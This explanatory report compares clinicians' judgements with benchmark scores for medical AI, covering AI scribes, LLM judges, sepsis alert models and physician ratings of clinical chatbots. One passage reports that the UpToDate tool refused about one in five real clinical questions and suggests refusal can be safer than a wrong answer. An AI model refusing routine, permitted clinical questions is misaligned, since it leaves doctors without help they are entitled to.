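# Frontline practitioners versus benchmarks in judging deployed AI

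## What do a benchmark and a practitioner each measure?

Hospitals, schools and law offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft medical notes, mark essays and search case law. Evidence of whether such a system is good enough comes from its score on a fixed test and from the judgement of the clinicians, teachers, lawyers and judges who work with it. The two can conflict, partly because they measure different things.

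An AI scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In one consultation, the clinician tells the patient not to go into work until the problem is sorted out, but the plan in one scribe's note omits this instruction. A reader can't catch this kind of omission by looking for false sentences in the note.

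The usual automated test would probably have passed that note. Developers check notes in bulk with an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that grades another system's output against stated criteria. Here, the judge compares the note with the transcript. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) deleted one known fact from each of several hundred notes and gave the edited and original versions to eight designs of judge. When shown one note at a time, no design flagged the edited notes reliably more often than the originals. The lead author works at Composo, which runs such a judge in production, and Composo's own judge also did badly.

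An AI scribe can also be approved after evaluators have found errors in its notes. Supply Ontario, a Canadian provincial procurement agency, gave every bidding vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals check the resulting notes. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), these evaluators found inaccuracies in the notes of all 20 products that the agency later approved. Seventeen of the products missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. But note accuracy carried 4% of the total score, against 30% for the vendor's presence in Ontario, and had no minimum mark, so a product could have scored zero on accuracy and still qualified.

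### Definitions

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of test items with an answer key or scoring rules, used to compare AI systems. Ontario's two recordings and points scheme amount to a very small benchmark. An **offline metric** is any score computed from stored data, outside the work where the system is used. Benchmark scores are offline metrics, and so is an error rate that a hospital calculates from last year's records.

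A **deployed system** is an AI system in use on real patients, pupils, clients or cases, including the interface and workflow around the model. In the scribe study, 31.3% of 565 notes contained at least one verified failure. Doctors can buy the products that wrote those notes, but Fox and colleagues tested them on recordings and transcripts with no patient record attached, so the figure is an offline metric rather than a measure of deployed systems.

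An **outcome** is what happened to the patient, pupil or client, as opposed to what anyone thought of the AI output. One example is whether the patient went back to work too early and came to harm. Neither the scribe study nor Ontario's test measured outcomes.

### How practitioners give their verdict

A **practitioner assessment** is a judgement of an AI system by someone who does the work. It can be a rating, a survey answer, a report, an edit or an override, and these support quite different conclusions.

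In a blinded rating, practitioners score outputs without knowing which system or person produced them. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* describes a study in which 30 blinded raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five recorded scenarios. The human notes scored higher in all five. The gap was widest for a case of back pain with background noise, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3. The comparison between note-writers is fair because they all worked from the same material and the raters did not know who wrote each note. However, it cannot show what a busy doctor would have done with the draft, and raters who see only the note cannot tell what is missing from it.

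The treating doctor knows what a draft note leaves out. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at the University of California, Davis that asked physicians whether each draft left out anything they would have written themselves. They said yes for 18% of the rated notes, including one that failed to document a CT scan the clinician had discussed. These raters were not blinded, and they had volunteered to try the AI scribe. They rated 356 of 7,545 notes. Each doctor was supposed to rate ten notes on each of two days, which was the beginnings of a **planned sample**, meaning cases chosen for review by a rule fixed in advance so that the results describe all uses. Most rated fewer, so the 18% is a weak guide to the other 7,189 notes.

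Surveys and interviews collect opinions about a system as a whole, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, for example, 11 of 19 comments about the tool's quality were positive, but 28 of 33 comments about its accuracy were negative. Such opinions are good evidence of whether doctors want to keep a tool and what irritates them about it, but they don't provide an error rate and may not match the tool's results. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers viewed notes written with an LLM's help more favourably, yet became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

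A **voluntary report** is feedback that a practitioner chooses to send, such as a thumbs-down, a comment or an incident report. One good report can establish that a fault exists, even a fault that no test designer had thought of. But reports don't show how common a fault is, because they lack a **denominator**, the number of uses from which they arose. Twelve complaints might come from 200 notes or 200,000, and nobody knows how many doctors met the same fault without reporting it. A run of similar reports can still be a **signal**, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation, though it doesn't prove a problem.

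Software can record practitioners' behaviour without a questionnaire. It can log every edit to a draft and every **override**, a practitioner's decision to reject or depart from what the system recommends, along with the total number of drafts and recommendations. But edits are hard to interpret. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words changed ran from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, a spread that surely reflects the doctors as well as the drafts. Doctors left 14.9% of the notes with available figures unedited, and the log doesn't show whether a draft was unedited because it was perfect or because nobody read it. *KnowBench* (2026), a benchmark from the scribe vendor Knowtex, still bases its score on how little clinicians change, so an omission that the doctor overlooks counts as a success. It gives the company's system 97.99% over more than a million signed encounters.

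The number of times practitioners override an AI can also be a poor measure of its errors. In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Kucharski describes a study of an LLM-based assistant in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions to edit their documentation. When they acted on a suggestion, they were more likely to adopt a harmful one than a beneficial one.

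### Four kinds of disagreement

"Doctors disagree with the benchmark" can mean at least four things, which people often run together.

The dispute may be about the **level** of quality. Raman and colleagues discuss an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which LLMs identified the medical condition in 95% of cases when given a complete written description, but only 34% when members of the public worked through the cases in conversation with the models. These were lay users, not practitioners, but the example gives some idea of how much performance can differ between a test and actual use. Such a gap matters when deciding whether to deploy a system at all, but it need not affect a choice between two systems, since both may drop by the same amount.

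That choice depends on how the products rank. Kucharski recounts a dispute over a paper in which general-purpose models outscored specialist medical tools on medical benchmarks. The maker of OpenEvidence, one of the specialist tools, rejected the tests behind that ranking. Rankings can also shift without any change in the products. When Fox and colleagues had an AI reviewer recheck a fifth of their notes under a more lenient instruction, the two scribes with the worst figures swapped places, while the best stayed first.

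Graders can also disagree about a **single output**, such as whether a particular note is acceptable. Fox and colleagues developed a method that lists the facts in the transcript and looks for each in the note. They then picked ten notes on which this method and the best of their eight judges had reached opposite conclusions. A blinded physician agreed with the new method on all ten, but the physician was an author of the study, and ten notes is a small sample. Matching averages can completely hide this kind of disagreement, because two graders may pass the same share of notes but fail different ones.

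Finally, people may disagree about **what should count as quality**. OpenEvidence complained that HealthBench, a benchmark made by OpenAI, rewards arbitrary matters of style, and gave the example of an answer marked 20% worse for lacking a specific email header. Ontario's 4% weighting for accuracy raises the same kind of question. More data will not settle these disagreements, because two people can agree on every fact about a note and still want different things from it.

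No single rate can measure all these kinds of disagreement. The unit is percentage points for a difference in level, places gained or lost for a difference in ranking, and a share of outputs for disagreement over outputs. Disagreement about criteria has no natural unit. Even within one kind, the figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. In the scribe study, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. Changing only the instruction to the reviewing model raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A claim that practitioners and a test disagree "30% of the time" is hard to interpret without the task, the kind of disagreement and the pass mark.

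### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Some measures compare a system's output with a known truth. **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the system flags. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of non-cases that the system also flags, because a system that flags everything has perfect sensitivity. Two of the judges in the omission study flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also flagged 32% of the complete notes.

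Both rates depend on where the user sets the threshold for a flag. **AUC**, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against false alarms at every threshold, does not. It equals the chance that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a judge gives suspicion scores of 8, 6 and 3 to three flawed notes, and 5 and 2 to two sound ones. The flawed note scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a flawed and a sound note, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With the threshold at 5.5, the judge catches two flawed notes and raises no false alarm. At 2.5, it catches all three but also flags one sound note. The AUC is the same at both thresholds, so a good AUC does not guarantee a tolerable number of alarms on the ward. Fox and colleagues report AUCs of 0.503 to 0.575 for the eight judges on omissions.

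Often nobody has an agreed truth, only two sets of verdicts. **Percent agreement** is the share of outputs on which the two raters give the same verdict. It flatters them when most outputs pass, since two people who wave nearly everything through will coincide most of the time. Cohen's **kappa** subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts independently, at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

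Take a benchmark's automated grader and a doctor who each judge the same 100 notes. Each passes 90, and they agree on 82.

| | Doctor passes | Doctor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| **Grader fails** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance, they would both pass a note 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.82. Observed agreement is also 0.82, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. Both give the notes a 90% pass rate, but of the 19 notes that at least one of them failed, they both failed only one. If each had instead passed 50 notes and they still agreed on 82, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.64.

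Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference to published claims. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges against human verdicts and found that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

Kappa can also mislead when failures are rare. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters agreed on 98 of 100 items with a kappa of 0.00. One rater answered yes to all 100 items and the other to 98, and kappa is zero whenever one rater never varies. The low figure reflects the shortage of "no" cases more than the raters' judgment. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes the same drop in kappa when one label dominates. For that reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.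 PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half for a pass-or-fail verdict. It would give the grader and the doctor above a seemingly high score of 0.64, although they agree on only one failed note. When failures are rare, the four cells of the table are more informative than any of these coefficients.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested gave nearly the same verdicts on every run but markedly preferred answers in one position on the page. People can also share a mistake, though how often practitioners do is a separate question.

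### Two starting positions

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that benchmarks help developers build methods and pick out promising models but "fundamentally cannot establish deployment readiness" in clinical AI. They point to models that topped benchmarks and then failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, and to others with modest scores that brought real clinical benefit. They want deployment decisions to be based on prospective studies, which follow a system over time as it is used. The milder claim in another abstract of *Position*, that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness, is easier to defend, since a very poor score is surely some evidence that a system is not ready.

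The other view starts from the strengths of benchmarks. In *healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) write that benchmarks provide "a stable goalpost", so that researchers can iterate quickly and measure progress consistently. Benchmarks are also cheap, whereas Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, call expert annotation the gold standard but slow and expensive. The Davis pilot collected 356 ratings from 31 physicians in two months, while the eight judges in the omission study produced 14,568 judgements. A fixed test can also put the same consultation through three products, which a clinic cannot do with live patients.

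The computer scientist Deborah Raji told Science News that the field relies on medical exams to evaluate AI because they are the most available tests and easy to run, even where they are "completely unrepresentative" of the intended use. The article, *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, also cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations of healthcare LLMs used real patient data.

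Even Raman and colleagues call benchmarks necessary but insufficient, so almost everyone here accepts them for screening. The remaining dispute is over how much a better benchmark could do. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an earlier ICML paper, argue that researchers can and should test medical benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a test captures the real task it stands for. Raman and colleagues accept that this would close part of the gap between test and use. They say the rest depends on what people do after reading the AI's answer, which a benchmark has no data on.

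## Do clinicians agree with the reported accuracy of hospital alerts?

Sepsis alerts are one example of AI predictions that can later be checked. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that scans patient records and warns staff when someone may be developing it. The records later show, more or less, which patients did. Many clinicians still find the alerts less helpful than their reported accuracy suggests, and in the best-known case the reported accuracy was itself misleading.

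### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that combines facts from a patient's record into a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. Across 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre, 7% of which involved sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, it raised alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors had already noticed. Of the patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) who had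 not received antibiotics in time.

In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the researchers had not done the required tuning of the model to the hospital, and that their threshold suited a rapid-response team screening many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

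Tuning is a better defence, because the model's accuracy varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

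### How doctors' own actions raised the score

Epic and Michigan also disagreed about the label, the record of who had sepsis and when it began, so they measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic relied on cases hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and it isn't penalised for missing cases they never recognise. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

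The model also used antibiotics as an input, which can cause what researchers call **label leakage**. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the model's score jumps at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. The model would be credited with 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

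In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much timing affected the model's calculated accuracy. They calculated it three times for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time counting only the scores the model had produced up to a certain point.

| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
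|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order for a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The last row is the relevant one for a doctor who wants an early warning, because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

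Leakage explains only part of the drop, because records also contain less data early in a stay, which makes prediction harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only scores from before treatment. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it relied more on doctors' actions.

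### The current version

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

The updated sepsis model is clearly better than the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. When they measured the new model against the moment clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

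Some leakage may remain in the new version. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, so its scores could not influence treatment. Under the definition of sepsis used to train it, the model was just as accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. But its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Across three standard definitions of sepsis, the overall AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

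Most alerts are still false. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of flagged patients turned out to have sepsis. If each score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

Researchers usually give each patient one score, which can hide this burden. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues first used this method on 31,951 hospitalisations. They took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then judged predictions hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within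 eight hours. The AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Clinicians receive alerts one at a time, so the hourly figures are closer to their experience. However, the researchers had not retrained the model on local patients, which may have made it look worse than it would in many hospitals.

Hospitals often mute further alerts on a patient for some hours after the first, so an early false alarm can silence a later correct alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53.

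### Patients and hours that the score leaves out

An accuracy figure covers only the cases in which the system gives a usable answer. Wong and colleagues, on Epic's advice, discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A nurse treating one of those patients would reasonably say the model had failed to warn her, but that failure isn't included in the AUC.

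Google's eye-screening system, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, had a similar problem in Thailand. It had performed about as well as specialists on stored images, but Google researchers who observed nurses using it in 11 clinics reported in 2020 that it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics lacked a properly dark room for taking the photographs. Nurses could sometimes read a slightly blurred image themselves, and were frustrated at having to send the patient to a specialist because the system had rejected it.

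Timing can also make a correct prediction less useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that many models are trained to predict. A model could flag sepsis several hours before the patient met that definition and still be later than these clinicians. But clinicians may spot sepsis sooner in a tidy case description than on a busy ward. Among the sepsis cases that the model caught in the study by Wong and colleagues, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first relevant order.

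### Why a good model can raise mostly false alarms

The AUC compares a patient who has the condition with one who doesn't, so it takes no account of how rare the condition is. The share of alerts that are true, called the **positive predictive value** (PPV), depends heavily on rarity:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

If 0.34% of patients at a children's emergency department have sepsis, 100,000 visits will include 340 children with sepsis and 99,660 without. A model that catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 15% of the other children, which would normally go with an AUC of around 0.9, would raise 306 true alerts and 14,949 false ones. Its PPV would be 2%, or one true alert in 50. If 10% of the children had sepsis, the same model would raise 9,000 true alerts and 13,500 false ones, for a PPV of 40%.

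The models in *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But at thresholds that caught most cases, they triggered 45 to 68 evaluations for every child they found who would develop sepsis, according to Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026). The researchers did not consider the models ready for use as stand-alone alerts.

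Raising the threshold improves the PPV only up to a point. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV of Epic's second version never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what staff do in response to each alert. Checking 50 children may be worthwhile if it takes a nurse a minute each, but probably not if every alert leads to blood tests and antibiotics.

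### A paediatric alert in use

The 0.34% in the calculation comes from *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), an independent validation at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and staff then met briefly to decide whether to treat for sepsis. The study compared 268,102 visits before the alert was introduced with 331,061 visits afterwards. The first period had 741 sepsis cases and the second had 1,114.

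The model predicted sepsis less accurately than the vendor had reported, once the researchers accounted for the threshold and timing of alerts in practice. But the average time to a first dose of antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a statistically borderline result, and children received intravenous fluids 16.7 minutes sooner. The 30-day death rate fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could be chance. Other changes between the two periods could also account for some of the improvement. Still, an alert with a disappointing accuracy score may be useful, particularly if it prompts staff to discuss a patient they might otherwise have left waiting.

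Evidence from other hospitals is mixed. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alerts in emergency departments were associated with 19% lower mortality. But the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which a septic-shock alert had almost no effect. The rate of early treatment was 39.0% when staff could see the alert and 38.9% when they couldn't. Hospital sites joined the trial in random order, which makes other explanations for the result less likely, but the trial tested only one alert.

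### What clinicians think of the alerts

The University of Pennsylvania surveyed nurses, doctors and other prescribers about its own sepsis alert five months after introducing it. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system* (Ginestra and colleagues, 2019) reports that the alert had a high positive likelihood ratio of 13, compared with 6 in the worked example above. This means that patients who went on to develop severe sepsis were 13 times as likely to trigger the alert as those who did not. But only 42% of nurses and 16% of doctors and other prescribers found it helpful, and few prescribers said it had changed what they did.

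These answers are compatible with the likelihood ratio, because an alert can be right and still unhelpful if the doctor already knows that the patient is deteriorating. Nurses may also have gained more from the alerts than doctors did because an alert gave them a reason to call a doctor, although the survey figures alone can't establish that.

Opinions of alerts vary elsewhere. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, found complaints about false alarms, alert fatigue and algorithms that staff could not understand. Staff also found alerts a useful complement to their own judgement, especially when a patient's data were hard to interpret. In an interview for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, one user of Sepsis Watch, another hospital alert, called it "very good at predicting patients".

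Radiologists can check an AI's suggestion against the image, so they rely less on predictions about the future. In PRAIM, a German study of breast screening published in 2025, radiologists could choose whether to use an AI tool, and did so for 260,739 of 463,094 women. Screening with the tool found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. This is encouraging evidence about radiologists working with the software, but the comparison was not randomised, and the radiologists' choices about when to use the tool could have affected the results.

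### When clinicians dismissed alerts that were right

The best record of clinicians' verdicts on individual sepsis alerts comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins ran at five hospitals. Each alert prompted a clinician to enter whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. Between 2018 and 2020, the system flagged 31,591 patient encounters, and clinicians entered a verdict on 89% of them, a much higher response rate than voluntary surveys usually get.

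Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 10,644 of the 28,243 encounters they evaluated. A later analysis of the records identified sepsis in only 5,388 of those. Clinicians also failed to confirm 29% of the evaluated cases that the analysis identified as sepsis. Based on these figures, clinicians and the analysis agreed on about 74% of evaluated encounters, with a kappa of about 0.40.

The records are not always more accurate than the clinicians. An automated definition can misclassify another illness as sepsis, and a clinician who answers "no" may be right at the time if the patient develops sepsis later. To find clearer mistakes, the researchers looked at patients identified as having sepsis who also received antibiotics for at least four days, or until death or transfer. Clinicians evaluated 2,463 of these patients' alerts within three hours and dismissed 712 (29%).

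Clinicians dismissed alerts more often when patients were younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis or were severely ill in other ways. They also dismissed more alerts on evening and night shifts, even after the researchers adjusted for the patient's condition. Some of these dismissals probably reflect uncertainty, but the pattern suggests that clinicians were most likely to reject a correct alert when they were busy or when the case looked unusual, and unusual cases are where an alert could add the most.

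Patients with sepsis received an antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or left it unevaluated. Confirming every alert might not save that much time, because clinicians probably confirmed the most obvious cases, which they would have treated quickly anyway.

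## Do doctors rate medical language models as benchmarks do?

Unlike a sepsis alert, a chatbot's answer to a doctor's question about a drug or a scan can't be checked against a later record, so researchers ask other doctors to judge it. In mid-2026, two teams did this with questions that doctors had put to AI tools at work, without telling the judges which tool wrote each answer. One team's physicians preferred general-purpose models such as GPT, while the other's preferred OpenEvidence, a tool built for doctors.

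### The NYU study

The study that favoured general-purpose models is the one OpenEvidence attacked in the dispute that Kucharski recounts. Researchers from NYU Langone Health in New York and the University of Texas at Austin published it in *Nature Medicine*. They began with 500 questions from MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* lists the scores:

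| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers objected that general-purpose models might have been trained on the benchmark answers. In response, the researchers added 100 real queries. According to heise online's *Medicine*, doctors had typed these into NYU Langone's own GPT system, and 12 physicians scored the tested systems' answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three physicians scored each answer. The researchers also included Google's AI search summaries, bringing the total to six systems and 1,800 ratings.

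The physicians' ratings fell into two tiers, with the three general-purpose models in the upper tier and OpenEvidence and UpToDate in the lower, about level with Google's search summaries. Both benchmarks also rated the general-purpose models higher.

The physicians' ratings matched the benchmarks less closely on how the systems within each group compared and how far apart the groups were. GPT scored almost nine points higher than Gemini on HealthBench, but the physicians' ratings put both in the same tier. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500, whereas the physicians saw a clear difference between them. A hospital that chose GPT over Gemini because of HealthBench might find that its doctors notice no difference.

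Part of the gap between the tiers may reflect caution. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports that UpToDate refused to answer about one in five of the real questions. A refusal is unhelpful, but it can be safer than a wrong answer, so UpToDate's position depends partly on how the scoring treats refusals. Reviewers flagged 52 errors in OpenEvidence's answers, including omissions that could affect patients' safety.

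### Real-POCQi

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents Real-POCQi, a benchmark of 620 lightly reworded questions that US physicians asked the clinical AI tool OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. For example, one physician asked what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass. For each question, a physician saw two answers side by side and decided which was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

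OpenEvidence came first on all five. Feng and colleagues measured its lead as a **win difference**, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, this was +25 points for OpenEvidence, about −2 for both Claude and Gemini, and −21 for GPT. In direct comparisons with GPT, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time, GPT more accurate 15% of the time, and the two equal in the rest. Many of OpenEvidence's wins were slight, however, and its win difference on accuracy fell to +10 when the researchers counted only verdicts of "much better".

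The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | NYU study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | NYU Langone's GPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Judges | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Judges matched to questions by specialty | None reported | Yes |
| Type of verdict | Score for each answer alone | Choice between two answers |
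| Number of verdicts | 1,800 | 1,156 |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Preferred systems | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

### Why the results might differ

Both studies took their questions from doctors who had already chosen a tool, and in both, the type they had chosen won. Doctors may use each type for different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, but takes a tricky case to a general-purpose model. If other doctors do the same, each study tested the winning tool on the questions that tool handles best.

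Feng and colleagues also tested the systems on 187 questions from HealthBench, and specialists comparing the answers preferred OpenEvidence, with a win difference of +14 on accuracy. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence had trailed GPT by 25 points on HealthBench. The two teams used different selections of questions and some different models, but the results suggest that the source of the questions isn't the whole explanation and that the grading may also matter.

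The two groups of physicians graded in quite different ways. Seeing two answers side by side makes it easier to notice an omission in one of them. The criteria also differed, as the NYU physicians scored clarity, which may favour fluent general-purpose models, while the Real-POCQi physicians judged sources, where OpenEvidence had its largest lead (+39). But both groups judged accuracy and completeness and reached opposite results on them, so the difference in criteria cannot fully explain the disagreement.

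Matching doctors to questions in their specialty could matter more. A cardiologist may spot an outdated recommendation about heart disease that another doctor would accept because it is well written. If general-purpose models make more such mistakes, specialists would rate them lower and other physicians would not. Neither study tested this, since neither had specialists and non-specialists rate the same answers.

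Recruitment is a weakness of Real-POCQi. OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the participating physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, starting four days after the NYU study came out, but only 214 (1.8%) responded and 149 completed the evaluation. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which, but these precautions don't make the respondents typical. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and they may have recognised its style or been used to it. Account holders gave OpenEvidence a win difference of +34 on accuracy, compared with +23 from the others, so familiarity may have enlarged its lead but probably didn't create it. The NYU study's weakness is its small panel of 12, which the tastes of a few physicians can sway.

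Newer models are unlikely to explain the difference in results, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked above OpenEvidence in one and below it in the other. OpenEvidence may have changed between the tests, but its maker publishes no version numbers that would confirm this. The teams may also have obtained its answers differently. Feng and colleagues used a direct software connection, partly to keep answers from being cut off or losing their formatting, while OpenEvidence says it refused the NYU researchers such a connection.

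Answer length explains GPT-5.5's poor result better than it explains OpenEvidence's good one. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference on accuracy was −23 when its answer was shorter and +2 when longer, so physicians may have marked it down largely for being brief. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and its win difference was +17 even when its answer was the shorter one.

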